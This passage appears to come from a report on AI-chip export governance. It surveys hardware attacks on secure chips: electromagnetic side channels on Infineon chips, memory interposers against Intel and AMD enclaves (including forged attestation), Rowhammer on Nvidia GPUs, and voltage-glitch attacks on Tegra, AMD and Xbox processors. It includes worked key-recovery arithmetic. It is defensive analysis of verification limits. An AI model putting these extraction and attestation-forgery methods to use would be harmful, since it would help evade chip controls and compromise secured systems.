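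The basic equipment cost about €10,000, including a computer. For the YubiKey, the researcher used a better oscilloscope that added about €30,000, but he is confident the cheaper one would have been enough. The expertise was harder to obtain than the equipment. The project lasted two years, with long breaks, and he gave it up for a time in 2023.

Roche estimates that the flaw had been in Infineon's chips for more than 14 years. Between 2010 and 2024, the chips passed about 80 evaluations under Common Criteria, an international certification scheme. One laboratory, TÜViT, carried out all of them. Most of the chips were certified at the highest of the scheme's five levels of resistance to attack. The rest, used as security modules in computers, were certified one level below.

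Roche recovered keys from only two products, the YubiKey and the Feitian card. His claim that every Infineon chip with the company's cryptographic library was vulnerable is an inference. On a newer chip, the Optiga Trust M, he saw the same leak during signature verification, and on the Optiga TPM he saw a similar pattern. Infineon would not confirm or deny that the chips were vulnerable, but it wrote a patch. Later evidence mostly supports his claim. Swissbit's *Security Advisory SB-2024-01* (2024) confirmed that its iShield Key 1 was affected, and heise online's *EUCLEAK* reported that Germany's federal office for information security had certified patched versions of several Infineon TPMs. The office also found that German identity cards were not vulnerable, though some use Infineon chips. Roche notes that large card makers often write their own cryptographic software, which would not have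 the flaw.

*Adventures in EM Side-channel Attacks* (Kondziela, 2025) describes how engineers at the security company NCC Group repeated part of the work in the two weeks they had. They could not get a commercial probe in time, so they made one from thin coaxial cable. They captured the signal and could make out the leak, but ran out of time before recovering a key. Equipment was therefore not much of an obstacle, but analysing the signals was, even with Roche's paper as a guide.

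Swissbit rated the flaw's severity at 4.9 out of 10 on the CVSS scale. CVSS scores are lower when an attacker must have the device in hand. That makes sense for a login key, which an attacker would have to steal first, but not for an AI chip whose owner is the attacker, because the owner already has the chip.

### Countermeasures and their costs

Constant-time code runs the same steps in the same time whatever the secret is. Roche suggests that Infineon could have replaced the Euclidean algorithm with modular exponentiation. When *n* is prime, *k*⁻¹ equals *k* raised to the power *n* − 2, mod *n*, and the sequence of multiplications depends only on *n*, which is public. This is slower, because the chip can't finish early when the numbers need fewer steps. The power used by each step also still depends on the data, so constant-time code would have stopped Roche's timing analysis but does not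 by itself stop correlation power analysis.

Masking is the main defence against correlation attacks. In AES, for example, the chip can pick a random byte *m* and work with *v* ⊕ *m* and *m* instead of *v*. Each of the two is random alone, so neither correlates with a prediction of *v*. The chip has to process two values instead of one, which takes more time or more circuitry, and it needs a reliable supply of fresh random numbers. Masking can also fail if done carelessly. Kocher and colleagues describe hardware that handles the mask and the masked value at the same moment. The average power use then doesn't depend on the secret, but its spread does, so an attacker can recover the key by comparing the spreads.

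A mask also has to be long enough. Roche explains that doubling Infineon's mask to 64 bits would not have been safe, because his method needs only about as many steps as the square root of the number of possible masks. For 64 bits that is 2³², or about 4 billion, which a computer can manage. Infineon decided to make the mask as long as *k*, but in most cases nobody can update the library on a chip already in use to add this fix. Yubico had switched to its own cryptographic library in firmware 5.7, but owners of older YubiKeys cannot install that firmware.

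A chip can add noise to make each trace less informative. It can draw random extra current, or insert random delays so that the same step occurs at a different moment in each trace. Noise is a weak defence by itself because the attacker can average it out. Ten times as much noise requires roughly a hundred times as many traces, so an attack that took 4,000 traces would take 400,000. At the pace of the FPGA that Kocher and colleagues attacked, that would take about 13 minutes. Attackers can often undo random delays by realigning the traces in software.

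The random current also wastes power. *High Efficiency Power Side-Channel Attack Immunity using Noise Injection* (2017) proposes reducing this waste by surrounding the AES circuit with hardware that suppresses the variations in its current, so that much less noise is needed to hide the remaining variations. The suppression hardware adds some overhead of its own.

Countermeasures also need extensive testing. Gamaarachchi and Ragel say a designer needs about 1.5 million traces to verify that a countermeasure works, compared with a few thousand to break an unprotected chip. Their GPU software did the calculations 1,300 times faster than a program using a single processor thread, which helps both designers and attackers.

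### How much of this applies to a large GPU?

A GPU is a difficult target for power analysis. *A Survey of Techniques for Improving Security of GPUs* (2018) explains that the traces are noisy and hard to line up because a GPU runs its threads in an unpredictable order and its many processing units work on separate tasks at once. The survey also describes an experiment in which Luo and colleagues still extracted an AES key. They built a model of the GPU's power use and tested 256 guesses for each byte, as one would on a smart card.

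The experiment shows that an attacker can overcome a GPU's noise, but the target was an AES program running on the GPU's main processing units. Many of those units were encrypting with the same key at once, which strengthens both the signal and the noise. An H100's identity key is inside a small security processor, and an attacker would have to separate that processor's signal from the noise of a chip that can draw hundreds of watts.

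*Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) reports the most detailed recent measurements. Gargiulo and Kulp wanted to help inspectors check what a GPU is being used for without trusting its owner's software. They clamped a current probe around the power supply cables of one Nvidia H200 and made 930 five-second recordings while it ran 17 language models and 25 other kinds of workload. Their program could tell whether the GPU was training a model, running one or doing something else with 97% accuracy, even for models it had not seen before. All the data came from a single GPU, so it is not yet known how well the method works on others.

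Gargiulo and Kulp tried to recognise workloads, not to extract a key, which would require far more information. Choosing among three kinds of work gives at most 1.6 bits of information per recording, and recording the same workload again gives the same answer. A private key has at least 256 bits, nearly all of which must be right. The signals from workloads and keys also differ physically. Training occupies most of the chip for hours, and the patterns that distinguished the workloads were mostly below 20 kHz. One cycle of a 20 kHz signal lasts more than 50,000 ticks of a GPU's main clock, whereas a bit of a key affects the current in a small part of the chip for perhaps a few ticks at a time.

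The H200 recordings do not show that the key is safe either. Capacitors and voltage regulators between the cable and the chip smooth out fast changes in current, so a probe on the cable would probably miss them even if they were strong at the chip. Roche held his probe directly over the chip and took a thousand times as many samples per second. According to Kocher and colleagues, magnetic probes can be effective on larger chips, and power analysis works even when cryptography uses only a small part of a device's power.

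The owner of a GPU also controls what else the chip does while it signs. Leaving the main processing units idle would remove much of the noise that Luo and colleagues faced. The owner can request as many attestation reports as they like, each with a new signature.

An attacker cannot average *k* over many traces because it is different for each signature. Roche had to recover a whole *k* from one clear trace, and a GPU's noise may well prevent that. But *d* is the same in every signature, and the chip multiplies it by *r*, which is public. In principle, an attacker could guess part of *d*, predict the power use of that multiplication and compare the prediction with thousands of traces, as with AES. Masking the multiplication would block this attack, but outsiders cannot easily check whether Nvidia's closed firmware does so. The permanent identity key is probably harder to attack this way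 than the attestation key because it signs only certificates, leaving far fewer signatures to record.

An attacker would also want something like Roche's Feitian card, meaning a GPU of the same model on which they could choose the key or at least run the signing code on known numbers. Without one, they would have to work out the security processor's design from its signals alone. The research could easily take longer than Roche's two years. But they would only need to do it once for each GPU model, and if the resulting attack were anything like EUCLEAK, each further chip would take hours or days.

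## What did the attacks on server memory in 2025 show?

An attacker who cannot pick out a key's faint signal from the noise of a large processor may be able to observe the key's use in the server's memory traffic instead. A server's main processor (CPU) keeps most of its data in separate memory modules, and that data travels over metal contacts that anyone with physical access to the server can reach. In 2025, two teams of researchers tapped those contacts and extracted secrets from Intel and AMD servers, including keys that Intel processors use to prove they are genuine. Neither team reported extracting a key from a GPU. But a full check of a rented GPU also requires a signed statement from the CPU, and one team passed the check by forging that statement.

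### Why encrypted memory gives away repeated values

Intel and AMD server processors offer three widely used trusted execution environments. Intel's SGX protects an enclave, an isolated part of one program. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine, the simulated computer that a customer rents on a shared server. In each case the processor encrypts data before sending it to the memory modules and decrypts it on the way back. The method is AES-XTS or its close relative AES-XEX. For each 16-byte block of data *P*, the processor computes

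*C* = *E*(*P* ⊕ *T*) ⊕ *T*,

where *E* is AES encryption with a secret key and *T*, the tweak, is a number that depends on the block's address in memory. As Sakurai (2026), in *TEE Anchor*, explains, the same data at the same address therefore gives the same ciphertext for as long as the key stays the same. Cryptographers call this deterministic encryption.

Someone who sees only *C* cannot recover *P*. But suppose a program keeps writing either "yes" or "no" to one address. An observer sees two ciphertexts there and can tell whenever the answer changes. Once the observer learns what one of them means, they can read every answer. With more possible values, the observer needs a longer dictionary of ciphertexts and their meanings. The dictionary helps only with data that repeats, and a random 16-byte block almost never does.

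Intel's first version of SGX, for personal computers, did not have this weakness. Its tweak changed with every write, so the same data was encrypted differently each time. *TEE.fail*, by Chuang, Seto and colleagues, says that Intel's server version dropped the changing tweak to raise protected memory from 512 MB to 1 TB. A changing tweak needs a counter for each piece of memory. With an 8-byte counter for every 64 bytes, 1 TB of memory would need 128 GB of counters, and the processor would have to look up and check a counter each time it fetched data.

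### Two attacks on older servers

Both teams tapped the memory with an interposer, a small circuit board that fits between a memory module and its slot. The WireTap team, from Georgia Tech and Purdue University, used one that only reads traffic. They recorded the encrypted traffic of an Intel server with DDR4 memory, an older standard, and built a dictionary from it. The Hacker News (2025) quotes the team as saying they extracted SGX attestation keys, which would let anyone pose as genuine SGX hardware.

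Battering RAM, by researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, uses an interposer to change some addresses on their way to the memory, so that two different addresses lead to the same memory cells. The processor controls access by address, so a program allowed to use one of the two addresses can reach data that the processor is protecting under the other. Intel acknowledges that this gave the researchers "arbitrary read/write access" to SGX-protected memory.

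KU Leuven says that the Battering RAM interposer costs less than €50 and that the attack also works on AMD servers. Keysight (2025), a maker of test equipment, says the two teams' interposers cost between $50 and $1,000.

KU Leuven also says that the attack leaves no trace. Treaty inspectors who rely on tamper-evident packages would still find the processor's package intact, because an owner can unplug a memory module, tap it and plug it back in without touching that package.

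### How TEE.fail extracted an Intel key

In October 2025, the Georgia Tech and Purdue researchers and one outside colleague (Chuang et al.) announced TEE.fail, which extended WireTap to servers with DDR5, the newer and faster memory standard. They built their interposer with tweezers and simple soldering irons. They recorded the traffic with an outdated logic analyser, an instrument for capturing digital signals, which was not designed for this job. They say hobbyists can build the whole setup from second-hand equipment for under $1,000.

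The previous cost estimate for such an attack was about $170,000. Chuang and colleagues attribute it to *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus*, a 2020 paper by Lee, Jung and colleagues about watching the unencrypted addresses on the bus. An official who used that figure to judge whether smugglers could afford such an attack would have overestimated the cost by a factor of at least 170.

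The $1,000 does not include labour or skill. The logic analyser could follow only one memory channel, while an Intel server needs at least eight modules, with 16 channels, before SGX and TDX will work. The researchers had to find out which addresses used which channel and alter the operating system so that the data they wanted passed through the channel they were monitoring. The server's owner already controls the operating system, but a thief who sneaked into a data centre would have to take it over as well. According to *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* (Goodin, 2025), the attack takes three minutes, and one version of the equipment fits in a briefcase.

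Intel's keys form a chain much like Nvidia's. Each processor has a Provisioning Certification Key, certified by Intel, that only one Intel enclave is supposed to use. That enclave uses the key to certify an attestation key, which a second enclave uses to sign reports about the software on the machine. SGX and TDX both depend on the first enclave, and its working data is stored in the server's encrypted memory, where the researchers could observe it.

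Chuang and colleagues attacked the secret number *k* in an ECDSA signature, and needed to watch only one signature. To multiply the fixed point *G* by *k* quickly, software commonly handles several bits of *k* at a time. With four bits at a time, for example, it first stores 16 multiples of *G* in a table, then picks the entry that matches each group of four bits. The software always fills the table in the same order, so an observer can record which ciphertext corresponds to which four bits. Each time the software picks an entry, the observer looks up the ciphertext and learns four more bits of *k*. After 64 steps, the observer has all 256 bits and can calculate the private key with the equation given earlier.

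Constant-time code does not stop this, because the observer compares values and ignores how long the steps take. On AMD's Zen 5 server processors, the researchers extracted signing keys from the constant-time ECDSA code in OpenSSL, a widely used cryptographic library. AMD had added a feature to these processors that hides ciphertexts from malicious software on the server, but it does not stop someone from reading them at the memory contacts.

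The Intel machine had the status "UpToDate", Intel's label for a fully patched system that a verifier should trust. The researchers used the machine's certification key to create their own attestation keys, then signed whatever SGX or TDX reports they liked outside any protected environment. Goodin notes that even a computer with another company's processor could use the stolen key to claim it had Intel's protection.

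### What this implies for a key inside a GPU

Intel's certification key is the closest counterpart to a GPU's identity key that researchers are known to have extracted from a current server. They reconstructed it from data that the processor had sent to outside memory, rather than reading it from the chip itself.

Chuang and colleagues report taking keys that belonged to software inside a virtual machine on AMD's processors, but they do not report taking AMD's attestation key. Sakurai makes a similar distinction, writing that an attacker who can read memory can forge reports on SGX and TDX because those systems keep the attestation key in main memory.

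An H100's identity key stays in a small processor on the GPU, and the H100's memory is in the same package as its processing units, so there is no slot for an interposer. TEE.fail therefore does not show that someone with $1,000 can extract a GPU's identity key. But it does show that designers have to keep the key, and every intermediate result that depends on it, inside the chip. If a GPU's firmware is closed, buyers have to trust that the manufacturer has done this.

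TEE.fail also shows in practice what can happen when many machines share a secret. Secret Network is a blockchain that uses SGX to keep its users' transactions confidential. Every computer that validates transactions holds the same master key in an enclave. Chuang and colleagues extracted another key from one such enclave and used it to obtain the master key, which gives access to the whole network's confidential data. They did not need Intel's certification key. Goodin reports that they attacked copies of the services to avoid harming real users.

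### How another computer's GPU passed Nvidia's check

The researchers also attacked dstack, Phala Network's tool for running applications inside TDX, optionally with Nvidia GPUs. A user who checks such a server expects a signed report from the CPU and another from the GPU. Chuang and colleagues could already forge the CPU report. For the GPU report, they presented one from a GPU in a different computer as if it came from their own server. They then ran two applications, one of them a front end for a language model, without any hardware protection, and the server still passed Nvidia's attestation.

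The signature on the GPU report was genuine, so this was not a theft of Nvidia's keys. The report was misleading only about which computer the GPU was in, because nothing in it identified the computer. According to Goodin, Nvidia's GPUs do not bind their attestation reports to the particular virtual machine that is using them.

Normally, the verification software in the CPU's protected environment closes this gap. The CPU's statement shows that this software is unaltered, so the distant user can conclude that it checked the GPU it was connected to. If an attacker forges the CPU's statement, the software can be anything, including a program that fetches a report from a GPU in another computer. The verifier's random nonce does not prevent this, because the attacker can forward it to that GPU to sign.

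Nvidia could stop attackers from using borrowed reports by having the GPU sign a fingerprint of its current session with the CPU. A borrowed report would then carry the wrong fingerprint. But an attacker with a stolen Intel CPU key could still connect a real GPU to an unprotected virtual machine, get a correct report from the GPU, and read the user's data as it passed through the virtual machine.

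How much the missing link matters for governance depends on what the regulator wants to verify. A location server that checks for one particular GPU would detect a borrowed report, because the certificate belongs to a different GPU, so a decoy would still need the expected GPU's key. But if a regulator wants proof that a particular training run used approved hardware and software, the owner could forge the CPU's statement, present a report from a compliant GPU and do the training on another machine.

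Nvidia told Goodin that physical controls, along with "trust controls such as those provided by Intel TDX", reduce the risk to GPUs, and promised more details once the research was out. Neither kind of control helps a regulator who suspects the owner, because the owner runs the physical controls and TEE.fail can forge TDX's reports.

### Why Intel and AMD do not plan to fix it

Intel and AMD still excluded physical attacks after the research came out. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025), a notice released with the research, confirms that the attack applies to its fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon processors and to Xeon 6, but leaves physical attacks of this type out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) states that, for the same reason, the company does not plan any mitigations. Intel says it explained the limits of its memory encryption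 in 2021. After WireTap and Battering RAM, it declined to issue a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of security flaws.

Chuang and colleagues reply that people use these products as if the exclusion did not exist. Intel and AMD designed server TEEs for data centres whose operators keep intruders out. Many blockchain services adopted them to avoid trusting an operator, and they let any computer with a valid attestation join, wherever it is. One of these services, BuilderNet, uses TDX and handles millions of dollars each month. The researchers showed that a dishonest operator could obtain BuilderNet's configuration secrets and profit from other people's pending transactions without detection.

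Goodin found more than a dozen organisations that described the protection in confusing or false terms. Nvidia had claimed that its confidential computing protects against "anyone with physical access to the servers", which appears to conflict with the exclusion in its white paper. HD Moore, the founder of the security company runZero, was surprised that Intel and AMD would call physical access out of scope "when it's the entire point".

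The manufacturers are entitled to sell a product with stated limits, and Intel at least stated them early. Moore's complaint is stronger when applied to the marketing. Chip governance is far more like the blockchain services than an ordinary cloud, because the verifier does not trust the person who has the machine. For that use, the manufacturers' position means that nobody is obliged to fix the weaknesses researchers find.

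Intel has indicated that it cannot change the memory encryption of existing processors with an update, according to Chuang and colleagues. An Intel spokesman told Goodin that full protection would make servers significantly more expensive to own and run. Intel does offer an integrity mode on its fifth-generation Xeon and some Xeon 6 processors, which it says can provide additional protection against attacks like Battering RAM. The mode detects altered data, so it should not hinder an interposer that only reads data.

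Programmers can protect selected data themselves. The researchers suggest placing a 64-bit counter with a random starting value next to every 64 bits of data, so that no 128-bit block repeats. This doubles the space the data takes up and requires rewriting each program that handles secrets.

### Location checks as the remedy

The attacks require access to the server, so the researchers also suggest checking that it is somewhere safe. At the time of TEE.fail, users could not check this. Daniel Genkin, one of the researchers, told Goodin that he could not tell whether a server was "in a reputable facility or an attacker's basement".

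For AI chips, this remedy is circular. Response-time checks can confirm that a GPU is in a safe location only if its key is secret, but the remedy relies on the safe location to show that the key is secret. It therefore needs independent evidence of one or the other.

The existing schemes get that evidence from people or organisations that users trust. The Proof of Cloud Alliance keeps a public register that links each processor's identifier to a physical location. Sakurai explains that registration can involve a visit by alliance members or radio tags that show tampering, and that additions need a majority vote. Secret Network reacted to WireTap by restricting itself to a list of known computers and suspending new ones.

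Sakurai's own proposal, TEE Anchor, is cheaper. The organisation that runs a data centre signs a certificate for each of its processors, and the verifier checks that the identifier in that certificate matches the one in the processor's attestation. The check takes about 5 milliseconds. It works even against an attacker who has extracted a key from a processor at home, because Intel's certificate ties the key to that processor's identifier, and the organisation has not signed a certificate for that processor.

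However, TEE Anchor relies on trusting the organisation to keep its machines physically secure from attackers, as Sakurai acknowledges. That may be acceptable to a bank choosing a cloud provider, but in export control the organisation that holds the machines may be the smuggler. It could extract the key from a processor on its own list, and every copy of that key would match the certificate. Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsements, which also let owners vouch for their processors, have the same limitation.

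Another scheme, Data Center Execution Assurance, relies partly on a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a separate security chip on the server's motherboard or a software version of one. The cloud provider certifies the TPM's key, so the scheme again needs a trustworthy owner and adds another key to protect. In May 2026 the Trusted Computing Group, the industry body responsible for TPMs, released a draft of its *TPM Active Interposer Mitigation Guidance for Data Centers*, so it evidently regards interposers as a threat to TPMs as well.

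A Proof of Cloud visit avoids this circularity because a person sees the machine. But the visit is a physical inspection, with the same costs and need for the owner's cooperation as the inspections CSET compared with pings. It also establishes only where the processor was on the day of the visit.

### Rowhammer attacks on GPUs in 2026

News reports in 2026 described several attacks on the memory of Nvidia GPUs that need neither an interposer nor physical access to the hardware. They use Rowhammer, a technique researchers had already studied extensively on ordinary computer memory. Memory chips store bits as electric charge in rows of cells, and a program that accesses one row many times in quick succession can disturb the charge in neighbouring rows, flipping some bits there from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0.

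Two teams announced such attacks, GDDRHammer and GeForge, in April. *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (Schneier, 2026) reproduces a report that they targeted two cards from Nvidia's Ampere generation, which preceded Hopper. GeForge caused 1,171 bit flips on an RTX 3060 and 202 on an RTX 6000. The attackers flipped bits in the tables that control which memory a program may use, which gave them access to all of the GPU's memory and then to the CPU's. Both attacks work only if the server's IOMMU, the hardware that limits which parts of main memory a GPU can reach, is off, as it is by default.

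A third attack, GPUBreach, by researchers at the University of Toronto, works even with the IOMMU on because it also exploits flaws in Nvidia's driver. CyberInsider reports that the researchers extracted secret keys from the GPU's memory. These keys belonged to applications that used cuPQC, an Nvidia library for encryption meant to withstand quantum computers. Neither Schneier's nor CyberInsider's account mentions any of the three attacks reaching a GPU's identity or attestation key.

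All three attacks were on cards with GDDR6 memory, whereas the H100 uses a different type. Error-correcting memory, which Nvidia recommends switching on, can repair some bit flips, but an attack that flips several bits at once may get past it. The attacks would mainly threaten customers who share a GPU with a stranger. The most an attacker can gain is control of the host computer, which an owner trying to evade export controls already has.

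## Can a brief electrical fault make a chip give up its keys?

Rowhammer corrupts data in a computer's memory. An attacker with physical access to the chip can also make the processor itself malfunction by disturbing it at the right moment for less than a millionth of a second, a technique called fault injection. Researchers have used it to take control of the security processors in an Nvidia chip found in cars, in three generations of AMD server processors and in Microsoft's Xbox One console. They also copied the secrets from which the AMD processors' attestation keys are derived. None of these researchers tested a data-centre GPU.

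### How a short disturbance causes an error

A processor works in steps timed by a clock. At each tick, its registers (small stores for the numbers in use) save whatever values have reached them, so every signal has to arrive before the next tick. Transistors switch more slowly at a lower voltage, so if the supply voltage drops sharply for a moment, some signals arrive late and a register saves a wrong value. A clock tick that comes too early has the same effect. A coil held over the chip can induce currents in its wiring, and a pulse of laser light can release charge in the silicon and switch individual transistors.

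Most disturbances do nothing or crash the chip. Occasionally one changes a number or makes the processor skip an instruction. The attacker resets the chip after each failure and tries again, usually using a small computer to automate the process.

*The Forgotten Threat of Voltage Glitching* (Bittner et al., 2021) points out that attacks with lasers or coils can target one part of a chip but need more sophisticated equipment than voltage drops do. A voltage drop affects everything on the same supply line, so the attacker has to target the fault by timing alone.

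A fault can expose a key by making the chip run code that it should have rejected. If the firmware's signature is invalid at start-up, the processor should jump to an error routine. If a fault makes it skip that jump, it runs the attacker's code instead, which can read any key that genuine firmware could read at that stage. Skipping a jump could also defeat a licence check, which matters for designs that let a regulator switch chips off.

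Alternatively, the attacker can disturb a calculation that uses the key and work out the key from the wrong answer.

### A wrong signature that reveals the key

Boneh, DeMillo and Lipton showed how in *On the Importance of Checking Cryptographic Protocols for Faults* (1997). Their best-known example is RSA, an older signature scheme than ECDSA. An RSA public key consists of a number *N*, which is the product of two secret primes *p* and *q*, and an exponent *e*. The signer has a private exponent *d* and signs a message *x* by computing

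*S* = *x*^*d* mod *N*.

A verifier raises *S* to the power *e* and checks that the result is *x*, mod *N*. Anyone who finds *p* and *q* can calculate *d*, but nobody knows a practical way to factor a real *N*, which has 600 digits or more, on an ordinary computer.

If *p* = 5 and *q* = 11, then *N* = 55, and the exponents can be *e* = 3 and *d* = 7. The signature on the message 2 is 18, the remainder when 2⁷ = 128 is divided by 55. The signature is valid because 18³ = 5,832 leaves a remainder of 2, the original message, when divided by 55.

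Most devices use a shortcut based on the Chinese remainder theorem that makes signing about four times faster. They do the calculation once mod *p* and once mod *q*, with smaller numbers, and then combine the two results. Here 128 leaves 3 when divided by 5 and 7 when divided by 11, and 18 is the only number below 55 that leaves both of those remainders.

Suppose a fault spoils the second half, so that the device gets 8 instead of 7. The only number below 55 that leaves 3 when divided by 5 and 8 when divided by 11 is 8, so the device outputs 8 as its signature. The attacker computes 8³ − 2 = 510 and finds the greatest common divisor of 510 and 55:

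gcd(8³ − 2, 55) = 5.

The greatest common divisor, 5, is one of the secret primes, and 55 / 5 gives the other, 11. The method works because the chip did the mod 5 half of the calculation correctly. The cube of the faulty signature is therefore still 2 mod 5, and subtracting 2 leaves a multiple of 5, in this case 510. Because the mod 11 half was wrong, 510 is not also a multiple of 11. A computer can find the greatest common divisor of two 600-digit numbers in a fraction of a second.

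The original attack by Boneh and his co-authors also needs a correct signature on the same message. The attacker computes gcd(18 − 8, 55), which is again 5. Arjen Lenstra noticed that the faulty signature and the message are enough. The longer journal version, *On the Importance of Eliminating Errors in Cryptographic Computations* (2001), also covers devices that do not use the shortcut. Extracting a key from such a device takes about 1,000 faulty signatures.

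The work was theoretical, and Boneh and colleagues knew of no published experiment. They thought the sensors in smart cards would probably make causing a useful fault cost more than an attacker could gain from it.

Nvidia's GPUs sign with elliptic curves, so the RSA calculation does not apply to their identity keys. ECDSA has a different weak point, the secret number *k* that has to be new for every signature. If a fault makes the random number generator return the same *k* for two messages with hashes *h*₁ and *h*₂, the attacker can subtract one signature equation from the other and get

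*k* = (*h*₁ − *h*₂)(*s*₁ − *s*₂)⁻¹ mod *n*.

In the earlier ECDSA example, with *n* = 23, the device signed *h* = 10 and published *s* = 20. If it signs *h* = 4 with the same *k*, it publishes *s* = 5. The attacker subtracts to get 10 − 4 = 6 and 20 − 5 = 15. The inverse of 15 modulo 23 is 20, and 6 × 20 = 120, which leaves a remainder of 5 when divided by 23. So *k* is 5, and the attacker can use it to compute the private key as before.

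The simplest defence is for the device to verify every signature before releasing it. In the RSA example, 8³ leaves a remainder of 17 instead of 2, so the device would discard the faulty signature. Verification would not catch a repeated *k*, because both signatures are valid. Verification can also be slow, and Boneh and colleagues describe a faster check for RSA by Adi Shamir. The device includes a small random number in both halves of the calculation, then checks that the two results leave the same remainder when divided by that number.

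### Nvidia's Tegra X2

Nvidia's Tegra X2, introduced in 2016, combines a main processor, a GPU and several small control processors. Tesla used it for driver assistance and Mercedes for in-car entertainment. When the chip starts, one of the control processors runs first and executes the boot ROM, the chip's first program, which can't be changed.

Bittner and colleagues worked on a module that anyone could buy. They read the unprotected first part of its boot ROM and found a loader that Nvidia uses for testing. The loader accepts a program over a serial connection, checks only a simple checksum and not a signature, and runs the program with the highest privileges. Fuses disable the loader in the chips Nvidia sells, but the boot ROM reads those fuses each time the chip starts, and a fault at that point makes the processor enter the loader anyway.

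The researchers had to alter the power circuit on the module's board, but they did not open the chip's package. Their equipment was cheap and widely available. An automated search first succeeded after about eight hours, and after that the attack usually took less than two seconds. The preparation took longer and depended partly on luck, because leaked source code for an earlier Tegra boot ROM helped the researchers a great deal.

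Bittner and colleagues extracted the Tegra X2's entire boot ROM and the keys for decrypting the next stage of Nvidia's firmware. From a patent and some of Nvidia's published files, they also inferred that the boot ROM holds 63 keys that Nvidia can assign to equipment makers, one each. A maker would use its key to send encrypted secrets to a factory it does not trust. Every Tegra X2 with the same boot ROM would contain the same 63 keys, so an attacker could get them all by breaking one chip, and nobody could replace them afterwards. Bittner and colleagues do not describe extracting an attestation key that is unique to each chip, like the one in an H100.

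Nvidia repeated the experiment and confirmed that the Tegra X2 and earlier Tegra chips were vulnerable. It told the researchers that all newer Tegra chips contained countermeasures.

### AMD's security processor

AMD's server processors contain a small security processor that manages SEV, AMD's encryption for virtual machines, and signs SEV's attestation reports. When the security processor starts, its boot ROM loads a public key from a memory chip on the motherboard and compares the key's hash with one stored in the ROM. If the hashes match, the ROM uses the key to check the rest of the firmware.

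In *One Glitch to Rule Them All*, Buhren, Krachenfels and colleagues (2021) replaced AMD's public key with their own and used a brief electrical fault to disrupt the comparison that should have rejected it. When this worked, the security processor accepted their key and any firmware they had signed with it.

The attack needs access to the motherboard, where the researchers soldered two wires to the lines that control the voltage regulator. They needed only a $30 microcontroller and a $12 programming device. Each attempt took about three seconds. Even with the best timing, fewer than 1 in 500 attempts succeeded, but a success took less than an hour on average. Finding that timing for a new processor took about half an hour of manual work and up to six hours of automated search. The attack worked on AMD's Epyc processors of the Zen 1, Zen 2 and Zen 3 generations.

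They obtained the secrets behind both kinds of attestation key that AMD used. The older kind, the Chip Endorsement Key, never changes, and AMD cannot revoke it. AMD designed the newer kind, the Versioned Chip Endorsement Key, to survive a firmware flaw. The processor derives it from a secret in its fuses, which it hashes 255 − *v* times for version *v* of a piece of firmware. Nobody can reverse a hash, so an attacker who steals the secret for version 7 can compute those for versions 6 and below, but not the one for version 8. AMD can then release version 8, and verifiers can require it.

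The boot ROM, however, reads the version number from the firmware itself, which the attackers had written. They set the version to 255, the highest possible, and the ROM passed them a secret from the top of the chain. From this secret they could compute the key for every version that AMD could ever release for that processor. To prove it, they signed the title of their paper with the extracted keys, and anyone can check the signatures against public keys from AMD's servers.

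These keys closely resemble those in Nvidia's GPUs, because AMD's security processor also derives them from fuses inside the chip. TEE.fail did not report extracting this kind of key from AMD's later processors.

Buhren and colleagues could not copy one AMD key, which decrypts firmware, because the cryptographic hardware that holds it does not let any program read it. They could still make the hardware decrypt data with it. If a GPU kept its identity key this way, a successful fault would let the owner use that GPU to sign false reports, but not copy the key to a decoy in another country. A location check could still be reliable after such an attack, though attestation of the GPU's software would not be.

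### The Xbox One

Microsoft launched the Xbox One in 2013 and later called it "the most secure product Microsoft has ever produced", according to TechSpot. In March 2026, Markus Gaasedelen presented the first public break of the console's boot ROM at RE//verse, a security conference.

Microsoft expected attackers to have the console at home for years, and an AI chip's owner has the same kind of access. It designed the software above the boot ROM so that it could replace any layer after a break, and so that breaking one version would not help with the next. The abstract of the RE//verse talk *Hacking the Xbox One* (2026) identifies the boot ROM as the only critical code without this protection. That code was short, at about 19 KB, and Microsoft had reviewed it heavily.

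Semiconductor Engineering's *Breaking The "Unhackable" Xbox One* describes how an attack got past the console's security with two faults during one start-up. The first made the security processor skip the step that turns on memory protection, which normally confines each part of the program to its own area. The second came while the processor was copying data from a storage chip whose contents the attacker, Gaasedelen, controlled. The processor then jumped to that data and ran it as a program. Each fault worked about 1% of the time, so both worked in about 1 start-up in 10,000.

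The attack gave Gaasedelen full control of the security processor and let him decrypt every stage of the firmware. *How the Xbox One Was Finally Hacked After 12 Years*, a CyberSec Guru blog post based on the talk, adds that he read out all the chip's fuses. It says that he started in early 2024, having never attempted a hardware fault. While tuning the attack, he restarted consoles up to millions of times and wore out several of their storage chips. The finished attack takes between one and 30 minutes and needs only a cheap microcontroller, a transistor and a few wires. He had to solder to the motherboard, but not open the chip.

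### Detectors, random delays and repeated checks

A glitch detector is a circuit that monitors the supply voltage and resets or shuts down the chip when it detects a suspicious drop. Modern smart cards commonly have one. A large processor is harder to protect because it has several voltage supplies and draws much more power. Nvidia has patented a design in which circuits on separate supplies monitor each other, so that a drop on one supply does not disable its own detector. The patent does not show that Nvidia's data-centre GPUs contain the circuit. Bittner's and Buhren's teams both consider the design promising, but they warn that some voltage drops may cause errors without triggering a given detector. A detector that monitors only the voltage may also miss a fault caused by a coil. Contestants in a public challenge broke the RP2350, a microcontroller that has glitch detectors.

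The Xbox attack provides little evidence about detectors. The CyberSec Guru reports that Microsoft had voltage monitors working only by the end of 2014, after the first consoles had gone on sale. The original model may still have had some such protection, because the conference abstract lists power irregularities among the things the boot ROM should detect. The CyberSec Guru also reports that the attack is confirmed only on the 2013 model, and that the later One S and One X have voltage monitors. This is at most mild evidence that the monitors work, because the later models differ in other ways too. Gaasedelen has no plans to attack the later models, but he suspects that the code that responds to the monitors could be vulnerable to a fault.

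Random delays make a fault harder to time. If the vulnerable moment lasts for *w*, and the delays shift it unpredictably within a longer period *D*, a fault at a fixed time hits it with a probability of about *w*/*D*. The Xbox One's boot ROM had 37 random pauses, which took up about half of the 300,000 instructions it executed, according to The CyberSec Guru. Gaasedelen largely avoided the problem by timing his faults from electrical signals that the chip produced shortly before the vulnerable moments, so only the pauses between the signal and the target mattered. He found those signals partly by measuring the chip's power use, so a chip that leaks little information through its power supply is also harder to attack with faults.

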